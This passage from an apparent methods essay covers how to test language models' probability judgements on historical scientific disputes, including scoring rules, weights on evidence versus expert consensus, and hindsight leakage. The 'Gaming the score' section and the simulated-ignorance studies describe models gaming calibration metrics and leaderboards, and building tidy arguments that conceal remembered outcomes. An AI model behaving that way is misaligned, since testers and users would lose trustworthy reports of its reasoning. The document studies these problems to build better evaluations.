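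0.3(1 − *r*)² + 0.7*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.3)²

She can't do anything about the 0.21. The rest is zero only if she says 30%.

Many natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, the same judge would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest answer and only 0.30 for answering zero. Training a model on that rule would teach it to assign a probability of zero to every claim it considers unlikely.

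The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most at the extremes. If a claim turns out to be true, lowering the probability a judge gave it from 1% to 0.1% raises the penalty from 0.980 to 0.998 under the Brier score, and from 4.6 to 6.9 under the logarithmic score. A probability of zero gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the tester should pick one before seeing any answers. The logarithmic score suits a test of dissent in that it heavily penalises confident dismissal of a true claim, the mistake people most want to catch. But a single mislabelled claim can then ruin a good model's score, so the Brier score seems the safer main measure for a small set.

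### Twenty claims and four judges

Take 20 dissenting claims, 5 of which later evidence vindicated. The consensus-follower gives each of them 5% and the contrarian gives each 80%. A third judge knows that a quarter of the claims are true but reads nothing, and answers 25% every time. The evidence-weigher gives 60% to each of the 5 true claims and 15% to each of the 15 false ones, so her Brier score is

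(5 × 0.4² + 15 × 0.15²) / 20 ≈ 0.057

| Judge | Brier | Logarithmic | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus-follower | 0.2275 | 0.79 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| Contrarian | 0.4900 | 1.26 | 0.3025 | 0 |
| Base rate only | 0.1875 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence-weigher | 0.0569 | 0.25 | 0.0569 | 0.1875 |

The last two columns come from a way of splitting the Brier score that Allan Murphy published in 1973. The tester sorts the claims into groups by the probability the judge gave them. *Reliability* is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that proved true, averaged over all the claims. *Resolution* is the squared gap between the group's share and the share in the whole set, averaged in the same way. *Uncertainty* is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of the whole set that is true. Here it is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for every judge. Then

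Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Confusingly, lower reliability is better, while higher resolution is better. *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses the clearer names miscalibration and discrimination. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended the split from squared errors to strictly proper scores in general.

The consensus-follower, the contrarian and the base-rate judge all have zero resolution, because each gives every claim the same probability. They differ only in how far that probability is from 25%. The consensus-follower beats the contrarian here because most of the claims are false, which isn't evidence of skill. The score to beat is 0.1875, which the base-rate judge gets without reading anything. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast has to score below the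 uncertainty, so its resolution must exceed its reliability term.

The evidence-weigher in the table is unrealistically good. Everything she rated at 60% was true, so she sorted the claims perfectly and her only fault was excessive caution. A more believable judge also gives 60% to five claims and 15% to fifteen, but three of the five and two of the fifteen turn out to be true. Her reliability is almost perfect at 0.0002, her resolution is 0.041, and her Brier score is 0.147. That score is only modestly better than 0.1875, but it may be about what a good judge would get in a real dispute.

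The split also needs many claims or coarse groups. If a model assigns 20 different probabilities to 20 claims, each group contains one claim, so the share of true claims in each group is either 0 or 1. Resolution is then at its maximum regardless of which probabilities the model assigned.

It also matters that the claims are grouped by the judge's answers, not by their outcomes. The believable judge gave the five true claims an average probability of only 42%. A critic who looked at those five alone would accuse her of bias against dissent, although her probabilities were almost exactly right. On the same five claims, the contrarian has a Brier score of 0.04, far better than anyone else's. Weather and economic forecasters have the same problem when the public judges them only after disasters. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with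 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available signal, and another deliberately added a large constant to each of those forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the exaggerator 6.96. Over the most extreme 5%, the exaggerator had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

### When one claim in a hundred is true

Whoever assembled the set in the example chose to make 25% of the dissenting claims true. Suppose the same judges give the same answers in a population where only 1% of dissenting claims are true. The consensus-follower now scores 0.0115 and the original evidence-weigher scores 0.0239, which reverses their ranking even though she still sorts the claims perfectly. Her score is worse because she gives a 15% probability to each of the false claims, which now make up 99% of the total.

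She hasn't become worse at reading evidence. Her answers include a prior that no longer fits, and the tester can take it out. Her 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. If she started from the 25% in the original set, odds of 1 to 3, then she treated the dossier as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 ÷ ⅓ = 4.5. The same sum turns her 15% into a ratio of 0.53. Applying both ratios to prior odds of 1 to 99 gives

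- 4.5 × 1/99 = 0.045, a credence of 4.3%, for a true claim
- 0.53 × 1/99 = 0.0053, a credence of 0.5%, for a false one

Her Brier score falls to about 0.0092, better than the consensus-follower's and that of a judge who always says 1%, who scores 0.0099. Her lead over that judge is small because squared error changes little between forecasts of 1% and 4%. Under the logarithmic score, where lower is also better, she scores 0.037 and the judge scores 0.056.

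Medical researchers routinely make this correction because a set of test cases usually contains a larger share of sick people than a clinic sees. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) states that this share may change, but sick people must look the same in the test set as in the clinic, and so must healthy people. A curated set of disputes probably breaks that condition. A tester who builds matched pairs picks false claims that resemble true ones, such as the XMRV claim, and leaves out ones like the claim that cannon fire makes rain. False claims in the real world are on average easier to spot, so the corrected score applies to a world where 1% of claims are true and all the false ones are as plausible as those in the test.

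The correction also requires the judge's starting probability, which a model's answer seldom includes. If the tester hasn't told the model what share of the claims are true, she can first ask for its probability for the claim alone, then divide that out of its final answer.

Engineers who build voice-recognition systems avoid the problem by leaving the prior out altogether. In the scheme that Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, describe, the system reports only a likelihood ratio, the tester supplies the prior, and true and false cases have separate averages with fixed weights. The standard version is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) uses to judge evidence about who wrote a text:

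cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over true claims + average of log₂(1 + LR) over false claims]

A judge who always reports a ratio of 1 has a cost of exactly 1. The evidence-weigher's cost is 0.45. If the other two judges also started from a probability of 25%, the consensus-follower's cost is 1.54 and the contrarian's is 1.91, so both did worse than a judge who always reports 1. These costs stay the same whether 25% of the claims are true or 1%, so cost is a better main measure than the Brier score for comparing models across sets of claims.

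### Measuring the pull of evidence and of consensus

A good score still doesn't show how a model reached its answers. The tester can find out by editing the dossier. In the ulcer case, she could write four versions, two of which include a trial result with a likelihood ratio of 10. To one version with the result and one without it, she adds a *consensus cue*, a statement of what most experts believe. Here, the cue is that most gastroenterologists reject the claim. She shows each version to the model in a fresh conversation. Suppose it answers as follows (the numbers are invented).

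| Dossier | No cue | "Most experts reject this" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trial | 20% | 8% |
| With the trial | 50% | 26% |

The change down each column is the effect of evidence with the cue held fixed, and the change along each row is the effect of the cue with the evidence held fixed. With many claims and several strengths of evidence, the tester can fit one equation to all the answers:

log-odds of credence = *a* + *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *c* × consensus cue

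The cue is −1 if the dossier says most experts reject the claim, +1 if it says most accept it, and 0 if it doesn't say what most experts think. The likelihood ratio is for the evidence alone. In the table, *a* is −1.39, the log-odds of the model's starting probability of 20%. The trial should have multiplied the odds by 10 but multiplied them by only 4, so *b* is ln 4 / ln 10, or 0.6. The experts' rejection cut the odds to about 35% of their previous value, so *c* is about 1.05.

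A model that follows Bayes' rule has a *b* of 1. Below that it moves too little on evidence, and above it too much. The three judges have quite different coefficients:

| Judge | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus-follower | near 0 | large |
| Contrarian | near 0 | negative |
| Evidence-weigher | near 1 | positive but moderate |

The editing is essential because experts have rejected every claim in an unedited set of dissenting claims. The cue therefore never varies, and its effect can't be separated from *a*. A model with a low *a* would give the same answers as one with a high *c*.

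The tester should also check whether the cue changes *b*. In the invented example, the trial multiplies the odds by about 4 in both columns. A model might instead respond well to evidence until it reads that experts disagree, and then stop responding.

The economist David Grether used a similar equation for people, with one weight on the prior and another on the evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) applied it to language models acting as jurors. When the prompt set the weight on the evidence above 1, larger models overreacted to the evidence, as Grether's equation predicts. If a prompt can change the weight, then *b* and *c* describe a model together with its instructions, and a tester should report both the model and the instructions.

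### The right weight for consensus

Expert opinion is evidence, so *c* should not be zero. Unanimous rejection by the ten partly dependent experts in the opening section was worth odds of about 10 to 1 against the claim, or a *c* of ln 10, about 2.3. The right value is lower when the dossier already contains part of what persuaded them, and would be zero only if it contained everything they knew.

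A head count is just as wrong in the other direction. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases in which the exact answer is computable. Two sources each issue three yes-or-no reports, and every report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they are copies. (The formula for dependent experts, which applies to numerical estimates, would give 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle two.)

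Shao and colleagues also tried telling models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases where the reports were independent. The mean squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044, because the instruction made them discard good evidence. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. Telling a model to ignore how many experts agree could similarly make its answers worse in a real dispute.

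One measured value of *c* looks far too high. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a passage and a yes-or-no question about it, and added that nine experts had all given the same answer. When that answer was wrong, the model's log-odds still moved towards it by 7.97, which multiplies the odds by about 2,900. The shift was 2.31 when the answer came from nine friends instead, and 3.70 when it came from nine other language models. Nine fully independent experts would justify a shift of 7.97 if each were right 71% of the time. The shift looks too large here because the model could read the passage itself, so the experts had little to add. The useful *c* in this experiment was actually zero, because Bajaj and Tiganj had picked the experts' answers at random, but that is a weaker criticism, since the model couldn't have known it from a single question.

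Nobody knows the correct *c* for geologists in 1926, so a tester learns more from how *c* changes between versions of the dossier than from its value. One version could say that ten experts had examined the rocks separately, and another that nine of them had taken their view from the tenth. *c* should be much lower for the second version, and if it is the same for both, the model is responding to the word "experts" and ignoring how they reached their view.

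### Who supplies the likelihood ratios

The equation requires a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and no one has a list of these ratios for real disputes. The ratios in the table on continental drift were invented. Statistics from the original study give a ratio that compares the hypothesis only with chance, and that comparison made the XMRV claim look certain.

A panel of specialists could estimate the ratios, ideally for disputes whose outcomes they don't know. If the panel overstates every log ratio by the same factor, for example by doubling it, a perfect model appears to have a *b* of 0.5. Random errors in the panel's estimates also move *b* towards zero. If the variance of these errors is half the variance of the true log ratios, a perfect model's *b* is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The model in the example above, with a *b* of 0.6, might therefore have responded to the evidence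 almost correctly. Comparing two models' values of *b* on the same ratios is safer than comparing either value with 1.

Language models are not yet a good substitute for the panel. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used a model to estimate ratios for search results that bore on 80 forecasting questions. When asked directly for the log ratio, the model gave inflated numbers, often with the wrong sign. It did better when asked, in separate calls, to rate from 0 to 10 how typical the results would look if the event were going to happen and if it weren't. The researchers added 0.5 to both ratings and divided one by the other, so no ratio could exceed 21. Because successive searches overlapped, the best version shrank each log ratio to about a third of its size. It still had the equivalent of a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probabilities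 and 0.088 for a model that revised its own probability after every search.

With enough outcomes, a tester can use them in place of the estimates. Igoe and colleagues sorted models' updates by size and checked how much more often a hypothesis proved true after a large update than after a tiny one. Their slope is 1 when updates are the right size, and values below 1 mean overreaction, the opposite of *b*. An untrained open-weight model that answered without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large on the log scale. A model they had trained had the highest slope, 0.89. Forty historical disputes would be too few to estimate such a slope with any precision.

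An easier approach is to vary something whose relative effect is known. A trial with 200 patients should move the log-odds about twice as far as the same trial with 100, however much evidence each patient provides. This holds only when chance is the main source of error. If the method may be faulty, as with Wegener's longitude measurements, extra data soon stop helping, and a model that doubles its update is wrong to do so.

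### Getting a probability out of a model

A tester can ask a model to state its credence, or read the probability that it assigns to the word "yes". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other. The 7.97 for Llama comes from word probabilities, so it doesn't translate directly into a stated credence. Users see the stated credence, so the main score should use it.

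The probabilities that models state cluster at the ends of the scale. This is a problem for the equation because 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, and a model already at 100% can't raise its probability when it gets more good evidence. Replacing 100% with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.9, so an arbitrary choice can change *b* a lot. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested an alternative on everyday inferences with 15 model set-ups. The model gave five candidate probabilities instead of one, with a weight on each, and Jhang took the weighted average. The share of answers at the ends fell in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most set-ups, the averages also moved less when new information arrived, so the method can lower *b* by itself.

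The wording of evidence also affects how far it moves a model's probability. Jhang introduced the same fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second wording moved the probability less in 13 of the 15 set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. If a dossier presents the experiments as facts and the experts' views as reports, some of the difference between *b* and *c* will come from the phrasing.

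The equation also assumes that pieces of evidence add up in log-odds and that their order doesn't matter. Igoe and colleagues checked this by giving models one supporting and one refuting result, first separately and then together. For the untrained open-weight model, the odds after seeing both results differed by a factor of more than five from the odds predicted by adding the separate effects. Some models also gave extra weight to whatever came first. A tester should therefore shuffle the evidence, ask several times, and average the answers. In *Agentic Forecasting*, five runs on one question had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging the log-odds did slightly better than averaging the probabilities.

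### Gaming the score

A strictly proper rule rewards a model for reporting its actual credence, however it arrived at that credence. Suppose that 4 of the 5 true claims in the set of 20 are famous, as are 3 of the 15 false ones. A model that has learned only that famous dissenters were usually right could assign a probability of 4/7 (57%) to each famous claim and 1/13 (8%) to each obscure one. It would be well calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.132 would be better than the 0.147 of the believable judge who read every dossier.

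Such a model only needs to have learned which stories people like to retell, which it would pick up from almost any text about the history of science. It doesn't need to have memorized how any dispute ended. Removing the label "maverick" from the dossier wouldn't help much if the name Wegener is still there.

The best way to avoid rewarding a model for relying on a claim's fame is to score it twice, once on the bare claim with its date and once with the full dossier, and give credit only for the improvement. A model that judges only by fame would score 0.132 both times and get no credit. The tester can also match the true and false claims on fame, for instance by how often books mention them, or report scores separately for famous and obscure claims. The coefficient *b* also helps, because it is near zero for a model that relies on fame.

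Developers who train on the test create a similar problem. If half the claims in every released set are true, a model can learn to centre its answers on 50% and will look well calibrated on any new set with the same split. Igoe and colleagues concede that their even split may explain why good calibration carried over between branches of biology. A tester can guard against this by withholding a second set with a different, undisclosed share of true claims.

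Rankings can undo the incentive to be honest even when the scoring rule is sound. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest and only the better score wins, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she claimed 95% instead, she would win whenever the event happened, which she thinks has an 80% chance. People do use such strategies in real contests. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said that he had modelled his rivals' entries as well as the games, and had chosen the submission most likely to win a prize.

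AI developers want to be first on a leaderboard, so they have the same motive to submit models that exaggerate their probabilities. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for picking a winner completely removes this motive. They propose holding a lottery for each event, in which forecasters with better scores have better odds, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that this method picks the best forecaster approaches certainty as the number of independent events grows, but a slightly better forecaster has only slightly better odds in each lottery. With a few dozen disputes, the method would often pick the wrong model, so a tester would do better to publish every model's score with its margin of error and not name a winner.

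## Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy for hindsight leakage is to tell the model to ignore what it remembers, with a line such as "Use only information available before 1 January 1927". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this *simulated ignorance*. It requires no training and can be used with any model, so if it were reliable, testers would hardly need the harder remedies.

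Telling a model to ignore what it knows is meant to prevent *lookahead bias*, which occurs when a prediction uses information from after the date it is supposed to have been made. Sarkar and Vafa ran an early test in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024). They gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 company earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The name COVID-19 didn't exist at the time of the calls, but it appeared in 12.2% of the answers, and in 6.8% when the model was told to consider only information up to the call. The model also picked the winners of very close US House elections 70–80% of the time, despite an instruction to use only information from before election day.

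Tests like these can prove leakage but can't rule it out. An answer that warns about supply chains without naming the pandemic might come from good judgment or from memory.

### How well models play along

Later studies measured how often models follow the instruction. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports success rates of about 82.5% for plain facts and 70% for word meanings, such as what "TikTok" meant in 2010. The rate was only 19.2% for the consequences of later events. For example, a model told to use a 2018 cutoff should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. Two models trained to reason at length did much better on these questions, at roughly 50% and 70%.

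Better wording also helps. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events from the 13th century onwards had ever occurred, telling it to assume a knowledge cutoff up to nine years before the event. With a plain instruction, the model denied the event 72% of the time. The rate rose to 89.5% when the model first had to restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date.

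But a model that is told the year is 1810 has to use its knowledge that a battle took place in 1815 to deny that it has happened. A high success rate therefore shows that a model can pretend not to know something, but not that it can reason without that knowledge.

Newer models don't always ignore later facts when told to, either. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a past cutoff date and asked for facts from after it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaked those facts about a fifth of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 42% of the time. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" caused less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit, and the instruction worked better before the question than after it. Ding and colleagues then trained small models to criticise answers containing facts from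 after the cutoff, which cut leakage in one of them from 77% to under 1%. The training taught that model to keep later facts out of its answers, but probably didn't remove them from its memory.

### Pretended and real ignorance

Li and colleagues tested whether knowledge a model is told to ignore still affects its predictions when the model doesn't state it. They took 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions came before the earliest knowledge cutoff of the nine models tested, so every model had probably seen them. The other 276 outcomes came after the latest cutoff, so no model had. The models answered both directly and with step-by-step reasoning, and with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If pretending not to know worked like not knowing, models given the instruction would do equally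 well on both sets.

The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. With direct answers, the remaining gap averaged 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three trained to reason at length, or about 0.07 overall. A judge who would otherwise answer 50% every time could improve her score by that much if she answered 58% for events that happened and 42% for events that didn't. The believable judge in the previous section, who sorted dissenting claims fairly well, beat the base rate by only 0.04, so a leak of this size could account for all of her apparent skill.

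Step-by-step reasoning didn't fix the problem. With the instruction, the remaining gaps were 0.067 for the ordinary models and 0.097 for the reasoning models. Yet about 98% of the ordinary models' written arguments and 99% of the reasoning models' mentioned nothing from after the cutoff. GPT-4o checked the arguments and agreed with human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36.

One example shows why a reader can't detect this kind of leak. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, a Gemini model wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting estimate, and then answered 4%. The argument is sensible and contains nothing from after the cutoff, but the model may have gone below its starting estimate because it had learned in training that there was no ceasefire.

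Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards reasoning models for both correct answers and tidy arguments, so the models learn to build a respectable argument for an outcome they already know. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and three models are too few to say much about reasoning models in general.

The newer questions might also have been harder, though human forecasters on Metaculus did only slightly worse on them, with a Brier score of 0.243 compared with 0.232 on the older set. Those scores don't account for how far ahead the models had to forecast. A model that fully obeyed the instruction to imagine itself in January 2023 would be forecasting at most about sixteen months ahead on the older questions and at least two years ahead on the newer ones. It might do worse on the newer questions even without leakage, so the 52% that remained could be an overestimate.

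A comparison between two models avoids this problem. Questions settled in the last three months of 2024 fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. Given the same questions and the same imagined date, DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen. The leak is therefore real, though its exact size is uncertain. Li and colleagues recommend against testing forecasts on any event from before a model's cutoff, which would exclude every dispute described so far.

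### Dating the claims in an answer

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check a model's argument one claim at a time. Their program splits the argument into single factual claims and searches for the earliest date at which each was publicly known. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the cutoff. The program then reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to find how much each one changes the prediction on average. This average is the claim's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The leakage rate is

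(total influence of the leaked claims) / (total influence of all the claims)

where influence is the size of the Shapley value, ignoring its sign. Suppose a model defends continental drift in a 1926 test with matching coasts (influence 0.2), glacial deposits (0.1) and magnetic stripes on the sea floor (0.3). Only the stripes come from after 1926. They are one claim in three, but the leakage rate is 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

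A claim can be hard to date. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a checking model flagged a description of June weather as a leak because June came after the cutoff, although the description covered only the usual climate.

Zhang and colleagues also built TimeSPEC, a method meant to prevent leaks. A model searches the web with a date filter and drafts an answer. A supervisor program dates every claim and removes the leaked ones. The model then searches again for replacements, which the supervisor also checks. Finally, the model writes its answer using only the question and the remaining claims.

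The test used 1,942 forecasting questions whose answers the models could have seen in training. Each cell below gives the leakage rate, followed by accuracy in brackets. Accuracy is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2% (80.5) | 2.7% (86.8) | 1.0% (83.9) |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% (79.9) | 1.7% (86.8) | 0.8% (84.0) |
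| Date-filtered search | 13.1% (85.4) | 8.9% (87.8) | 4.7% (84.2) |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% (83.9) | 1.0% (87.4) | 0.8% (83.9) |

Compared with unsupervised search, TimeSPEC reduced leakage by 83–89% and accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.5 points. The drop in performance varied more on three other tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.835 to 0.818 on US Supreme Court rulings, from 0.724 to 0.613 on ranking company shares by their returns in the first months of the pandemic, and from 0.889 to 0.695 on basketball players' salaries.

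Zhang and colleagues treat these losses as a measure of how much apparent skill came from leaks, and call the lower share score what an honest analyst could have scored. That seems too generous. A random ranking would score 0.5, and 0.613 corresponds to a correlation of 0.23 between the predicted and actual rankings, over months dominated by a disease that nobody had heard of at the cutoff. The model that writes the final answer may have found real clues, but its memory of the outcome may also have affected the ranking, since removing leaked claims from the prompt doesn't erase that memory.

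In a scientific dispute, a model could leak the outcome without stating any fact from after the cutoff. If it has learned that continental drift won, it can argue for drift as of 1926 by citing Molengraaff's suggestion about the Atlantic ridge and van der Gracht's point about the Alps, while omitting equally respectable arguments against drift. Hindsight would have guided the selection, as it can for a human compiler, but the leakage rate would be zero because every claim predates the cutoff. Claude's 1.0% rate in the table is therefore weak evidence of how much hindsight affected its probabilities.

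### Leaks through search

Zhang and colleagues also used 827 questions whose answers no model could have seen. The leakage rate was below 1% without search and 17–19% with date-filtered search, so almost all the leaked claims in the searches must have come from the search results.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited search-engine date filters on about 390 settled Metaculus questions. They set the filter to the day each question opened, collected roughly 100 pages per question, and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about the answer.

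| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had an old publication date but newer contents. A database of missile tests first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. A 2016 article contained no newer information itself, but a list of related stories beside it included a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page could also reveal an answer by what it left out. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which implied that there hadn't been one.

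The researchers then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions that each had at least one page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. Nearly all the benefit of searching on these questions therefore came from leaks.

A stricter filter can remove most of these leaks. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan et al., 2026) added a program to delete search results containing later information. After filtering, 1.37% of 10,000 results still contained later facts. Across four models, scores out of 100 were 12.7 to 16.4 points lower with this program than with a date filter alone. All 27 model set-ups in the main benchmark scored within 11 points of each other, so the choice of filter mattered more than the choice of model. The program discarded more than half of the results, including legitimate ones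 such as schedules of future events, so removing leaks doesn't explain the whole drop.

A date filter is almost useless for a dispute from 1926. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit, pages with earlier cutoffs had more leaks (46% for 2021, 27% for 2025). No web pages existed in 1926, and a scan of an old paper usually appears on a modern page with a catalogue entry, an introduction or links to related works. The tester should give the model a fixed dossier and no access to search, which prevents all leaks from web pages but doesn't remove what the model remembers.

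### Why old scientific disputes should be harder

These studies mostly concern news, markets and law, and nobody seems to have compared pretended and real ignorance on old scientific disputes. There are good reasons to expect the instruction to work less well on those disputes.

The outcomes of past scientific disputes are well known. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because the press covers elections and wars heavily. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, likewise found more leakage where models remembered the facts better. Few tournament questions are as familiar as continental drift, which appears in almost every school geography book. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a model that could see the names in a dispute seemed to recall the winner, and the instruction does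 not remove those names from the dossier.

The outcome of a dispute also affects much more than one fact. A model can set aside an election result and keep nearly everything else it knows about politics. Moving plates explain earthquakes, volcanoes, mountain ranges and the spread of fossils, so a model that ignored them would have to set aside most of the geological explanations it learned. The closest measurement of this difficulty is the 19.2% success rate on the consequences of later events, and each of those consequences followed from a single event.

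Even the vocabulary reflects how the disputes ended. "Subduction" is a standard term because geologists accepted plate tectonics, and the name "Helicobacter pylori" dates from after most of the early work on ulcers. A model told that it is 1926 or 1984 can avoid both terms. But it learned about spiral bacteria in the stomach largely from texts that link them to ulcers, and it will probably keep that association whatever name it uses.

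Leakage was also very high when Liu and colleagues asked models to list notable computer science papers published before a given date. Under every prompt they tried, at least 38% of the answers leaked, and for GPT-4o the figure was 80% or more.

The long gap may help a little. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o revealed 67% of events that happened a week after the cutoff but only 12% of those a year after it. Any model can tell that plate tectonics doesn't belong in 1926, so mentioning it by mistake should be rare. Memory also had only a small effect on outcomes in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, where the task was to propose research questions in astronomy. Still, the plain language model's only questions that led to a refutation were for early periods, whose later literature it could have memorised.

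The instruction may also distort answers in the opposite direction. A model told that it is 1926 might imitate a typical geologist of that year and give drift a probability of 10%. This would look like deference to consensus, even if the model would weigh the evidence well when speaking for itself. Such imitation lowers the model's probability for every dissenting claim, while memory raises it for those that were later vindicated. The two effects could combine to produce a sensible 25% for drift, and the tester could not distinguish it from good judgment.

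### What a leaky test can still measure

Telling models to ignore what they know may leave every score too high. The test can still rank the models, but only if memory helps them all equally, which having read the same textbooks does not guarantee. Suppose half the claims in a test are true and two models learn nothing from the dossiers. The first remembers no outcomes, gives every claim a 50% probability and has a Brier score of 0.25. For the second, memory only doubles the odds in the direction of the truth, so it gives every true claim 67% and every false claim 33%. Its Brier score is 0.11, and it gets every verdict right.

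Models differ in how much they leak. *Agentic Forecasting* notes that larger models memorise more, and *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, reports that excluding questions from before each model's cutoff affected some models more than others. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, Qwen 3.5 Flash came second of four models with the strict filter and last with the date filter alone. The differences were small enough to be chance, but the best model's lead over the worst also shrank from 4.7 points to 1.4. A ranking from a leaky test is believable only when the differences are large, and most believable between models of similar size and training data.

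It is much safer to compare the answers one model gives to different versions of the same dossier. In the previous section's invented example, adding a trial to the ulcer dossier raised a model's credence from 20% to 50%, which multiplied the odds by 4. If memory had already multiplied the odds by 9, the two answers would be 69% and 90%, and the trial would still multiply the odds by 4. The effect of memory cancels out, so the estimated weights on evidence (*b*) and on expert opinion (*c*) are still correct.

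The cancellation fails if the model is so confident of the outcome that it gives 99% both times, because it then appears to ignore evidence that could have changed a less confident answer. It also fails if remembering the outcome changes how the model interprets the trial. The tester should therefore estimate the weights from claims where the answers stay well away from 0% and 100%, and check whether the weights are similar for famous and obscure claims.

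A leaky test can also expose a bias when a model's errors go against what it remembers. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a bacterium causes ulcers, but only 40% once the dossier adds that most gastroenterologists reject the idea. The model is deferring to experts it should know were wrong, and it would probably defer at least as much in a live controversy, where it has no outcome to remember. The tester can draw this conclusion only if the prompt didn't tell the model to pretend that it was 1984, because a model given that instruction might just be imitating a doctor of the time.

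## Disguised disputes and altered laws of nature

A model told to ignore how a dispute ended may still recognize the dispute. A tester can disguise it by replacing the names and technical terms in the dossier with neutral substitutes. Another approach is to invent a world where a familiar law of nature is slightly different, so that a model answering from memory gives the wrong answer.

### Real disputes with the names removed

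*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a small experiment in which an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival accounts was a *reinterpretation*. The paper defines a reinterpretation as a theory that makes the same predictions with less structure.

Einstein's theory of 1905 is the clearest example. The year before, Hendrik Lorentz had explained why nobody could detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. In his theory, motion through the aether changes the length and mass of objects by exactly the amount needed to make the motion undetectable. Einstein made the same predictions without an aether. Another historical pair came from 1998, when two teams of astronomers found that distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected. They concluded that the expansion of the universe is speeding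 up, which astronomers now attribute to dark energy. In a rival account, a haze of grey dust dimmed the stars. The last historical pair was quasicrystals and Linus Pauling's rival explanation, twinned crystals. The experimenters made up two more pairs as controls.

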